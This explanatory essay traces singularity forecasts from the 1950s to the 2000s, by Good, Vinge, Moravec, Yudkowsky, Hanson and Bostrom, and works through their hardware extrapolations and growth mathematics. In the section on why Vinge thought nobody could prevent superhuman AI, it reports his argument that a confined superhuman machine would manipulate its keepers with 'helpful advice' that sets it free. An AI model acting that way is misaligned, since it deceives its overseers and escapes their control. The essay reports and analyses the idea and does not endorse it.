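# Predictions of a technological singularity in the 1990s and early 2000s, and how they were later assessed

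## What did people mean by a technological singularity in the 1990s?

A technological singularity is a predicted point at which machines smarter than humans drive change too fast for people to foresee what follows. The idea took its modern form in the 1980s and 1990s, mostly among American computer scientists, science-fiction writers and futurists, and several of them put dates on it. Vernor Vinge, who wrote science fiction and taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted when computers would match the human brain. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that a machine could pass as a person in conversation by 2029, and that the singularity itself would come in 2045. Some of these dates have passed and others are close. Checking them requires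 knowing what each date referred to, because the word "singularity" had several meanings, and the people who used it argued about them at the time.

### The word

It goes back to a memorial essay. The mathematician John von Neumann, who helped to design the early electronic computers, died in February 1957. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as we know them. That single sentence is all there is. Ulam gave no date for the conversation and none for the singularity. He also put no quotation marks around the sentence, though he did around the remark just before it, so the word may be his own and not von Neumann's. (Mathematicians have a technical use for it: arbitrarily close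 to an essential singularity, a function takes almost every possible value. Whether either man had this in mind, the essay leaves open.)

Ulam also wrote that most of his friend von Neumann's guesses about the course of the Second World War were right. But von Neumann had also thought another calamity extremely likely almost immediately after the war, and it did not happen.

Vinge recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. The earliest printed use recorded in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, under *Singularity*, is his opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*, which Vinge lists in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In the *Omni* piece, he wrote that we would soon create intelligences greater than our own, and that history would then reach a transition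 as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He also complained, as a writer, that an author who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Vinge explained how he differed from von Neumann. Both expected a future that people could not know, but von Neumann attributed this to technological progress in general, while Vinge attributed it specifically to technology creating something smarter than a human.

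### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The argument for that cause dated from the 1950s. Alan Turing, the British pioneer of computing, said in 1951 that once machine thinking started it would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes the passage in a timeline of early ideas. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described a mechanism in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). He wrote that a machine that was good enough at design could design a better machine, and that at that point an "explosion" would clearly occur.

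Later writers quote the version of the argument in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could do the same again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this feedback loop an intelligence explosion, and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He found it curious that hardly anyone made this point outside science fiction (the remark is reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*).

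Good also thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Vinge (1993) reprinted that forecast alongside the argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, but the century ended without such a machine. Good's guess about the design has held up better than his date. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks.

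The argument and the date need to be assessed separately, because the argument describes what would happen if someone built the first machine, not when that would happen. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but this requires each improvement to make the next one at least as easy to find. If the problems get harder faster than the machines get better, the machines will keep improving, but more and more slowly.

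### Three meanings

By the 1990s people were using the one word for at least three ideas.

Accelerating change is the oldest of them. Here the singularity is where a long historical trend leads, as in von Neumann's remark. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, find the idea earlier still, in the work of the historian Henry Adams. In 1904 Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal output doubled, and he later extended the law to thought. By 1909 he was predicting that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or sooner. His use of coal as the measure is a reason to be a little wary of anyone's choice of curve.

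An intelligence explosion is Good's feedback loop. It does not depend on a long-term trend, and could in principle begin after decades of stagnation if somebody built the first sufficiently capable machine. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) later defined it as a chain of events by which human-level AI leads "fairly rapidly" to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. They gave "technological singularity" as another name for it. Treating the two terms as synonyms is common, but it makes the argument harder to follow.

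The third idea is a horizon beyond which prediction fails. Vinge used the image of a black hole for this in his *Omni* piece. He repeated the idea in an interview that Elon University excerpts, saying he had chosen the word "singularity" because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". This is a claim about forecasters as much as about machines, because the horizon depends on who is looking and how much they need to know.

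Vinge held all three views, but each can be held without the others. Technology could keep accelerating without any machine ever surpassing human intelligence; in his 1993 essay, Vinge thought this would bring a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed. Similarly, an intelligence explosion might be quite predictable in outline. The views also rest on different evidence. A steady record of faster chips bears directly on accelerating change but only weakly on whether machines can redesign themselves. Some writers divide the idea more finely: Fisher and Severini cite a count of nine overlapping theories, and *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012) lists nearly twice as many.

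### What the mathematics allows

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity has no finite value. Fisher and Severini describe a technological singularity as a point at which exponential progress approaches something like a vertical limit. Exponential growth cannot literally reach such a limit, because it multiplies by the same factor over equal periods, so the curve gets steep but has a finite value at every date.

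Two quantities both start at 10 and reach 20 in year 5. One doubles every five years. The other follows the formula 100/(10 − t), where t is the year.

| Year (t) | Doubling every five years | 100/(10 − t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 |
| 8 | 30 | 50 |
| 9 | 35 | 100 |
| 9.9 | 39 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 40 | no finite value |

For the first five years, an observer with rough data would struggle to tell the two curves apart. The exponential then reaches 40 in year 10 and 160 in year 20, with no special point along the way. The "knee" where it seems to turn upward on ordinary graph paper moves whenever the range of years on the axis changes. A double exponential, whose exponent itself grows exponentially, is steeper still but also finite at every date.

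The other curve is an example of 1/(T − t), where T is the singular date, here year 10. Its first doubling takes five years, the next two and a half, the next one and a quarter. Those waits add up to exactly ten years, so infinitely many doublings fit in before T. The difference lies in how growth depends on size. An exponential grows at a rate proportional to its current level:

dx/dt = kx

The curve with a singular date grows at a rate proportional to the square of its level:

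dx/dt = kx²

Good's loop can produce either. If each generation of machines is twice as capable as the last and takes half as long to design its successor, growth follows the right-hand column. If each generation takes the same time, growth is exponential, and if each takes longer, it is slower than exponential. Good's famous passage gives no rate, so it is consistent with any of these. Since no physical quantity becomes infinite, a real process that followed 1/(T − t) for a while would have to leave the curve before T, so T can at most mark a date by which the formula has stopped working.

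### Some terms the forecasters used

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, first described the trend in 1965. At that pace, the number grows 32-fold in ten years and about 1,000-fold in twenty. The trend is a pattern in the industry's output, and no law of physics guarantees it.

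MIPS stands for million instructions per second. An instruction is one elementary step of a processor, such as adding two numbers. Moravec used MIPS to measure computers and to estimate the brain's computing power. The measure is rough because an instruction on one chip may do more work than an instruction on another.

Price-performance is the computing speed that a fixed sum, usually 1,000 dollars, can buy. If that sum buys 100 MIPS in one year and 3,200 MIPS ten years later, price-performance has doubled five times. The choice of sum matters a great deal for a forecast, because a national laboratory can afford a given speed decades before a household can.

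Turing proposed the Turing test in a 1950 paper. Judges converse by text with a machine and with a human, and the machine passes if they cannot tell which is which. The test's difficulty depends on the rules, especially how long the judges have and how well they know the weaknesses of such machines.

Human-level AI means a machine that can do the intellectual work a typical human can. Many people now call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The boundaries are loose, and Fisher and Severini decline to define AGI precisely.

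### The setting

Much of the early argument about the singularity took place in small groups. Transhumanists, who want people to use technology to overcome their biological limits, had the magazine *Extropy* from 1988 and the *Journal of Transhumanism* from 1998. One group of them, the Extropians, also had a busy email list. Outsiders teased them. In 1994, for example, the magazine *Science Fiction Eye* described an illness whose victims talk excitedly about the Singularity and think it pointless to work in "doomed" industries like microelectronics.

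In September 1998 the list's members spent two weeks debating Vinge's idea. Finney (1998), in *Singularity*, opened a selection of the posts by asking whether people could understand minds far beyond their own. He answered that they might grasp a few simple things, much as a butterfly knows enough about humans to avoid them. The economist Robin Hanson asked why faster processors should mean faster progress. He pointed out that progress had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that a century of much faster calculating machines had barely changed the pace of progress. Finney replied that computers might still be too weak to make a difference. Another member argued that companies already design things no single person can understand, so the Singularity had arguably happened.

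Vinge then reduced his position to the claims that a few more years of technical progress could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence, and that the progress that followed would be harder to understand than any before it. Hanson gave up in exasperation and concluded that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" only that big changes would come with superhumans, and that Vinge's opinions about how soon and how fast were not part of the concept. This distinction is useful for checking the predicted dates, because a date can be wrong without refuting the concept.

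Outside events gave these discussions a wider audience. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a computer that could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match, and Finney soon cited it as a machine that could examine billions of positions without error. Vinge's 1993 essay had listed large computer networks that might "wake up" among the routes to superhuman intelligence, and during the internet boom of the late 1990s such a network reached offices and homes across the rich world. Popular books followed, including *The Spike* (1997) by the Australian writer Damien Broderick, who expected the upheaval around 2050, or maybe even 2030.

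The main forecasts are about different events. A computer as fast as a brain may lack the software to be intelligent, and a machine that passes a Turing test may be unable to do most jobs. Forecasts with different dates in the table therefore do not always contradict each other.

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | What was predicted | Date named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | Within the twentieth century, "more probable than not" |
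| Moravec | 1988 | Computing power equal to the brain's, in a supercomputer | Before 2010 |
| Moravec | 1988 | The same computing power in a 1,000-dollar personal computer | By 2030 |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 |
| Broderick | 1997 | A technological singularity | Around 2050, perhaps 2030 |
| Moravec | 1998 | Computing power equal to the brain's, in cheap machines | The 2020s |
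| Kurzweil | 1999 | Machines that pass the Turing test | By 2029 |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | The singularity, as a merger of human and machine intelligence | 2045 |

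## Why did Vernor Vinge expect superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030?

Vinge based his dates mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. In a paper for a NASA symposium held on 30 and 31 March 1993, he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because a prediction of "within thirty years" can be repeated indefinitely, and the writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years.

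### Four routes and one trend

Vinge listed four ways superhuman intelligence could arise. People might build computers that were "awake" and smarter than any human. A large computer network and its users might wake up together as a single superhuman entity. People might become so closely linked to computers that they could reasonably be called superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

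Vinge counted the variety of routes as a reason for confidence, but he said that three of the four depended on better hardware. In a note added to the essay in 2003 and reprinted with it in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he conceded that the fourth, biological route also depended on hardware indirectly. A long stall in hardware would therefore have delayed all four.

Vinge called the work on networks and interfaces "Intelligence Amplification", and thought it was very likely an easier route than pure AI because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. He suggested letting human-computer teams enter chess tournaments. He also thought the internet might bring about the Singularity first. Including these routes makes his forecast harder to check. He estimated that in 1993 a PhD with a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence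 test, but nobody considered that the Singularity.

Vinge's paper includes no calculation linking the hardware trend to his dates. He cites Moravec for the "amazingly steady curve" of hardware progress, and the nearest thing to a derivation is his account of an August 1992 workshop at Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker. Most participants agreed with Moravec that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032, which is close to Vinge's own window. A minority thought the largest computers of 1992 were already within a factor of 1,000 of the brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. If speed doubles every two years, a gap of 1,000 closes in about 20 years, around 2012, and a gap of ten billion in about 66 years, around 2058.

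The window also leaves little time to develop the software. Vinge expected programming a mind to be tricky, with many false starts, and he concluded that self-aware machines would probably not arrive until hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain. If hardware might not even match the brain until 2032, it is hard to see why he ended the window for superhuman intelligence in 2030.

### Why he thought nobody could prevent it

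A hardware trend can at best show when such machines become possible. Vinge argued that competition would then lead people to build them, an argument that Fisher and Severini point out was new in 1993. He argued that each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids it only ensures that somebody else will get it first. He thought this would hold even if every government understood the danger and feared it.

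He used similar reasoning against two safety measures. Eric Drexler, who wrote about nanotechnology, had proposed confining superhuman machines so that people could examine their results safely. Vinge compared such a machine to a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Given years of their own time, he argued, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. The other measure was to build strict rules into the machine's mind. Vinge thought rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competitors would prefer the dangerous kind.

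This argument is about motive, and a strong motive to build something doesn't mean it can be built by a particular year. Vinge also offers little evidence for the argument. The only ban on thinking machines he mentions comes from a novel, Frank Herbert's *Dune*.

### The signs he said to watch for

Vinge described the signs people should see if he was right. Automation would take over higher and higher levels of work, eventually causing the mass unemployment that people had long predicted. Radical ideas would also spread faster. When he started writing, an idea took decades to enter the general culture, and by 1993 it seemed to take about eighteen months. He acknowledged that he might just be losing his imagination with age.

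Vinge expected that if he was wrong, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. Some computers would be very powerful, but none would ever become conscious.

In a written exchange with his critics in 1998, Vinge imagined an analyst in 2050 explaining why the Singularity had obviously never been possible. The explanation he found most likely was "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which holds that the most software can achieve rises with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each doubling of hardware power would add the same fixed amount to what software can achieve, so making hardware a thousand times as powerful would add only about ten of those amounts. Vinge called the formula "a bungle" because he had no measure of how effective software is.

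Vinge suggested watching how people made very large programs. If they kept to deterministic software engineering, he would bet on the Counterpoint. If they turned to unpredictable, biological methods, the Singularity was probably on its way, and in ten or fifteen years animals might be the best comparison for the most powerful systems. Today's neural networks fit the second description fairly well, since their makers train them instead of writing out their rules.

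Vinge took seriously the possibility that the Singularity would never happen. In the email debate of September 1998, collected by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he ranked the outcomes by likelihood, though he called it foolish to bet. He thought the most likely outcome was a very fast transition arising from networks of many small computers. The second most likely was no Singularity, because people would never learn to manage complex software.

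In his 2003 notes, Vinge still thought the window of 2005 to 2030 was reasonable. But he also wrote that his essay had missed the strongest argument against the Singularity, which was that people might have all the hardware they needed and still be unable to organise it into anything superhuman. He also distinguished a "hard takeoff", in which the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff", in which it takes decades or even more than a century. Planning would be far easier in a soft takeoff. The most nightmarish version he could think of was a hard takeoff during an arms race, with two states handing all control to their machines in the last hours.

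Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, described in more detail how the Singularity could fail to arrive. In his scenario, large software projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Since nobody can make proper use of faster machines, demand for them falls, manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law ends even though no physical limit is near. He called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams" and pictured nerds in old people's homes in 2040 asking where the Singularity was.

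Vinge now attributed the stall to customers who had no use for the chips, whereas in 1993 he had attributed it to designers who could not cope with their complexity. In both versions, software could slow the hardware trend on which he had based his dates.

Vinge then described three long futures without a Singularity: a return to nuclear standoff, a lasting golden age, and a cycle of disasters and recoveries. He found the cycle much more plausible than the golden age, but still regarded the Singularity as the most likely outcome short of catastrophe.

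### Yudkowsky's four years

Vinge wrote that progress would be "much more rapid" once superhuman minds drove it, but he gave no rate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became well known for his warnings about AI, supplied one in an essay he first wrote in 1996. In a later edition, *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (Yudkowsky, 2001), he asked what happens if computing speeds double every two years and computer-based AIs do the research.

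Suppose the AIs start out exactly as good as the human researchers they replace. Their first doubling of computer speed takes two years. They now run on the faster computers and think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes them one year by the calendar. The doubling after that takes six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

On paper, computing speed becomes infinite four years after machines reach the human level. This is the 1/(T − t) curve again.

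The argument does not establish when the four years begin, so Yudkowsky estimated the date by extrapolating hardware trends, much as Vinge had. He expected human-equivalent computers around 2035 in the text that Hanson quoted in 1998, and in 2021 in a later version.

The waits add up to four years only if research consists entirely of thinking, each doubling takes the same amount of thinking as the last, the AIs move to the faster computers at once, and no physical limit interferes.

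If every new generation of chips also had to spend three months in a factory, and faster thought couldn't shorten this, the wait between generations would shrink towards three months but never below it. Speed would eventually grow about sixteenfold a year, but it would never become infinite, because an infinite number of generations would take forever.

Now suppose each doubling takes *h* times as much work as the one before. The researchers have become twice as fast in the meantime, so each wait is *h*/2 times the previous wait. As long as *h* is below 2, the waits add up to a finite total:

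total = 2 / (1 − *h*/2) years

| Work for each doubling, compared with the last (*h*) | First four waits, in years | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The same (1) | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | Infinite speed after 4 years |
| Half as much again (1.5) | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 | Infinite speed after 8 years |
| 90% more (1.9) | 2, 1.9, 1.81, 1.71 | Infinite speed after 40 years |
| Twice as much (2) | 2, 2, 2, 2 | Ordinary exponential growth |
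| Three times as much (3) | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 | Growth slows down |

So the explosion can continue even as research gets harder, as long as the difficulty less than doubles each time the speed doubles. Near that threshold, small differences in *h* greatly change the outcome.

Yudkowsky told Hanson that the scenario illustrated positive feedback but was not itself plausible, because nothing justified continuing the doublings forever or giving AIs exactly human abilities. He also considered it pessimistic, since it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. His confidence came instead from his belief that, given as much computing power as a brain has and a "Manhattan Project" to help him, he could produce an intelligence beyond the human level within five years. He expected the Singularity to follow between an hour and a year later. This prediction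 can't be tested because he never received a project of that kind.

### Hanson's objections

Hanson writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to them, and an email debate followed.

Hanson's own comment made the most sustained case against an intelligence explosion. He argued that intelligence could shoot up to infinity only if making oneself 1% smarter stayed equally hard as one got smarter. In the cases he knew of, it gets harder. Schools teach the most valuable things first, so extra years of schooling eventually bring less benefit. Factory workers improve quickly at first, then more slowly. Average IQ scores had risen a great deal over the century, but steadily, without accelerating. And for decades computers had been making chip engineers more capable without speeding up Moore's law,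 because chips had become harder to design.

He also argued from economics that if a worker starts to think faster, the cost of some kinds of production falls once. Output jumps, but there is no reason for it to grow faster afterward.

Hanson challenged Yudkowsky's version by asking whose computing power was meant to set the pace. If it was all of humanity's, then the tripling of the world's population since 1930 should have shortened the doubling time for computer hardware, and it hadn't. If it was only that of hardware researchers, then doubling their number next year ought to halve the doubling time, which Hanson didn't think anyone expected.

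In reply, Finney proposed adding all human brainpower to all computer power. Computers would dominate the total within a few decades, and if their problem-solving methods were as good as people's, the world's ability to solve problems might grow with the total. Hanson accepted this for the sake of argument and estimated that the total would then double perhaps every two years, but he wasn't sure this was fast enough to be what Vinge meant. Damien Sullivan pointed out that the feedback loop was already running, since engineers used each generation of chips to design the next, and he saw no reason for it to become explosive instead of exponential.

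Vinge mostly offered an analogy. Animals adapt at the speed of natural selection, humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads thousands of times faster than natural selection, and machines would run them faster still. This analogy makes a speed-up easy to believe, but it doesn't answer Hanson's objection because it leaves out how hard the remaining problems are.

Vinge conceded more on another of his claims, that people could no more understand superhumans than goldfish can understand people. Hanson replied that goldfish cannot understand people because they lack any capacity for abstract thought, which people have. Vinge admitted he had no "killer argument" against this. He still leaned intuitively towards his own claim, but found a view like Hanson's increasingly plausible.

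### Do diminishing returns rule out an explosion?

Eighteen years later, the computer scientist Toby Walsh observed that most AI systems improve quickly at first and then get stuck. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) illustrated the consequence with a machine that keeps redesigning itself, each time improving by half as much as the time before. Even after infinitely many redesigns, its intelligence would never more than double.

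Walsh and Yudkowsky both add up a series in which each term is half the one before. Yudkowsky assumes that each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Walsh applies the same series to the size of each improvement, so infinitely many improvements never add up to more than a fixed limit.

But the ceiling need not be low. Walsh gets his figure by assuming that the first redesign makes the machine 50% more intelligent. If the first redesign triples its intelligence, the same halving brings it close to five times the original level. Shrinking gains also don't always imply a ceiling. Gains of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on add up to a total that eventually exceeds any number. To rule out an explosion, one has to show that the gains shrink fast enough, which Walsh assumes in his example.

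I think the best answer to the objection is that effort can grow faster than returns diminish.

 

In Yudkowsky's loop, the researchers double in speed each time, so progress slows only if the research becomes more than twice as hard each time. Chip companies kept up Moore's law for decades without doubling their engineering staff every two years, which would have meant a thousandfold increase in twenty years. If only people count as effort, each doubling took less than twice the work of the last, and machines doing the research themselves would make progress faster and faster. Hanson also counted the engineers' computers. By that measure, effort may have grown as fast as the chips did, in which case the loop would only continue the existing exponential growth. Hanson and Yudkowsky were still arguing about how quickly AIs could improve themselves in blog posts in 2008 and in person in 2011.

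Walsh's second argument, which he thought one of the strongest, was that getting better at a task is different from getting better at learning. Programs had become more accurate at recognising speech, but they had not improved their own learning algorithms. In 2016 people still had to do that. This is a good reason to doubt that any capable AI will set off an intelligence explosion, but it is weaker against Yudkowsky's scenario, which begins with machines that can already do AI research.

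These objections do little to undermine Vinge's dates. Walsh expected superhuman AI in 30 or 40 years (around 2046 to 2056) and denied only that runaway growth in intelligence would follow. Vinge's dates are for the arrival of the first superhuman intelligence, and the objection relevant to them is his own, about software.

### Hanson's alternative

Hanson did think that growth might speed up enormously, but he based this on economic history. In "Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes" (2000), he fitted a series of exponential curves to estimates of world output over two million years. In his model, output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 909 years under farming, and every 6.3 years under industry. (The world economy has grown more slowly than the industrial rate because, in the model, it is still a mixture of farming and industry.) These figures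 are less precise than they look, since there are no records of Stone Age output.

The economy grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. Another jump of similar size would make the economy double every nine to sixteen days. Each earlier mode of growth multiplied output by a few hundred before the next one took over. Hanson inferred from this that a new mode might appear within the next century, though he called the inference weak.

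The forecast assumes that a pattern of two transitions will continue. It doesn't need a machine that redesigns itself or any estimate of the brain's computing power. When a magazine later printed Hanson's view that a discontinuity "more dramatic" than the agricultural and industrial revolutions lay ahead, he complained that the wording was too bold. His last draft had said that one "just as dramatic" might come.

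## How did Hans Moravec turn the size of the brain into a date?

Unlike Vinge, Moravec showed how he derived a date from the hardware trend. He estimated how much computing the brain does, then extended the trend until a cheap computer could do as much. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), he put that point in the 2020s.

### From the retina to the brain

Nobody could measure the brain's computing directly, so Moravec started with the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Researchers understand what it does fairly well, and roboticists had written vision programs that do something similar. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each reports edges or movement in its own small patch of the image. The retina makes these million detections about ten times a second, and a vision program needs about 100 computer instructions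 for each one:

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 1,000 MIPS

The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If brain tissue does as much computing for its size as the retina, then:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second

The ratio of brain size to retina size is rough. The dimensions Moravec gives for the retina (less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick) imply only that the brain is at least 30,000 times as large. In a magazine article the next year, *Rise of the Robots* (Moravec, 1999), he counted only the layer of the retina that processes the image. He put the brain at 75,000 times the weight of that layer and rounded the result to the same 100 million MIPS.

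Moravec's estimate of 100 million MIPS allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He accepted that this was probably too little to simulate a real neuron. His figure is for very efficient programs that imitate the combined function of groups of about a thousand neurons. Roboticists had such programs for detecting edges, but nobody had them for the rest of the brain, so his hardware estimate depended on a good deal of software that did not yet exist.

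Moravec checked his estimate for the brain against Deep Blue, which examined 200 million chess positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine one position, so for chess alone, Deep Blue was equivalent to a computer running at about 3 million MIPS, one thirtieth of his estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would explain why he and Deep Blue were so evenly matched.

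This is weak support, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. If the estimate for the brain had been three times higher, an efficiency of one ninetieth would have sounded just as plausible.

### Other estimates of the brain

The journal published comments on the paper, with Moravec's replies, as *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998). Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, objected to scaling up from the retina by volume and preferred to count neurons. The retina has about 100 million, and the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. Multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by that ratio gives 1 to 10 million MIPS for the brain, so on Sandberg's figures Moravec's estimate was 10 to 100 times too large. Sandberg concluded that it might be 10 to 100 times too small, but this looks like a slip.

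In the 1980s, Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from its number of neurons and got 10 million MIPS. He later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina (*Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec, 2004). He told Sandberg that two small neurons use as much of the body's resources as one neuron twice the size, so he expected evolution to favour the most computing per unit of volume, regardless of the number of cells.

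Another of Sandberg's estimates was actually higher. He divided the cortex, the brain's outer layer, into about 100 million columns of neurons, each connected to 1% of the others. If each connection carries 100 signals a second and a computer needs one instruction per signal, the total is 10 billion MIPS. Moravec didn't think counting signals was very useful, because the same number of signals can produce very different amounts of useful computation.

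Another commentator, Paul Hughes, suggested that microtubules, tiny structures inside each neuron, might also compute, which would raise the estimate at least 100-fold. Moravec replied that his method would already include any such computation, because he had estimated how much computing a program needs to match the retina's output, whichever parts of the cells produce it.

This is an advantage over counting parts, but it depends on the retina being typical, and Moravec admitted that he didn't know whether it was. Because vision is so important and the retina has to be thin enough to let light through, evolution may have packed it unusually densely with computation, which would make his estimate too high. But tissue that doesn't have to be transparent may be better organised, and then his estimate would be too low.

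The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar forecast at about the same time in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He estimated the brain's computing power at about 10¹⁷ operations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 5,000 synapses (connections) each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal. He treated this as close to an upper limit, since large groups of neurons often have to fire together to produce a signal that stands out from the noise. For the lower limit he used Moravec's 10¹⁴, so his range is only partly independent of Moravec's estimate.

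Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997 and assumed speeds would double every 12 or 18 months. Supercomputers would then reach the lower limit between 2004 and 2008 and the upper limit between 2015 and 2024. AI researchers might have to wait up to ten years longer to get such machines. He hoped neuroscientists would learn enough about the brain's basic principles for the software by about 2012, which he called a "wild guess".

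In October 2005 Bostrom added a postscript saying that IBM's Blue Gene/L, at 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, had passed Moravec's figure. The hardware had arrived on time, but he knew of no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. In 2008 he wrote that he had only meant to set out the case for superintelligence by 2033, and that he thought its probability was below 50%.

### Why wait for a 1,000-dollar computer?

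Moravec estimated that the largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of 100 of the brain's power, and that those of 2008 would be more than powerful enough to match it. His date is later because he didn't think anybody would use a supercomputer to run a humanlike machine. Supercomputers cost tens of millions of dollars and were needed for scientific work that nothing else could do, while plenty of people could do a humanlike machine's work cheaply. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only once their "brains" cost about $1,000.

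One commentator, David Villa, disagreed. He thought it would be worth 20 million dollars just to prove that human-level AI was possible. If a machine costing 20 million came close to human intelligence, one costing 30 or 40 million might exceed it and could help to design cheaper and better ones. Moravec replied that the investment would have to be at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and that too few people saw a need for it or believed it would pay off. Since spending more money would bring the date forward by only a few years, he preferred "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020".

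Villa was closer to what happened. AI companies now fill data centres with expensive processors to train a single model, long before anyone can run an equally powerful one on a 1,000-dollar computer.

### How much the date depends on the doubling time

Moravec used data on 150 computers to plot how much computing power, in MIPS, $1,000 had bought since 1900. After the Second World War the figure doubled every two years, then every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months by the late 1990s.

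A fast desktop computer at the end of the 1990s ran at about 1,000 MIPS. To reach 100 million MIPS, computers would have to become 100,000 times as fast, which takes 16.6 doublings. The table shows when this would happen, counting from 1998, for Moravec's estimate and three others.

| Estimate of the brain's power | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million MIPS (Moravec, 1988) | 2011 | 2018 | 2025 |
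| 100 million MIPS (Moravec, 1998) | 2015 | 2023 | 2031 |
| 10 billion MIPS (Sandberg's columns) | 2021 | 2033 | 2045 |
| 100 billion MIPS (Bostrom's upper limit) | 2025 | 2038 | 2051 |

If the estimate of the brain's computing power is wrong by a factor of ten, the date moves by only three to seven years. The doubling time matters more, because an error in it accumulates with every doubling. If computers double in speed every 24 months instead of every 18, Moravec's date comes eight years later, about the same delay as if the brain were nearly 50 times as powerful as he thought.

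Moravec wrote that suitable computers would appear in the 2020s "at the present rate". But he gave that rate as one doubling a year, which would produce them in about 2015, or a year later if the starting point is the 500 MIPS that he said AI programs had in 1998. The 2020s fit a doubling time of 18 months much better, so his forecast was more cautious than his graph implied.

He also had to argue that the trend would last another three decades. He recalled that experienced engineers had warned in the mid-1970s that chips were close to their limits. They said that the components were barely larger than the wavelength of the light used to make them, and that the chips would soon produce more heat than anybody could remove. Manufacturers solved these problems, and progress sped up. Similar warnings appeared in 1996, but Moravec expected existing methods to last about another decade, after which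 new components that exploit quantum effects would gradually take over. The engineers of the 1970s had been too pessimistic, but that doesn't show that the next set of problems has a solution.

### The 2010 date and its missing condition

Moravec had made a similar forecast ten years earlier. In *Mind Children* (Moravec, 1988), he wrote that 10 trillion operations per second would be enough for a humanlike computer. If the trend continued, he expected supercomputers costing $10 million to reach that speed before 2010, and personal computers costing $1,000 to reach it by 2030.

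People often quote Moravec's 2010 date without mentioning the price of the hardware. For example, AGIRecord's *Hans Moravec*, an entry on a website of AI predictions, gives 2010 as his date for computers with humanlike abilities and marks it as wrong. But the date was for hardware, which arrived early. Moravec noted that in 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars and measured their combined speed at over 10 trillion operations per second.

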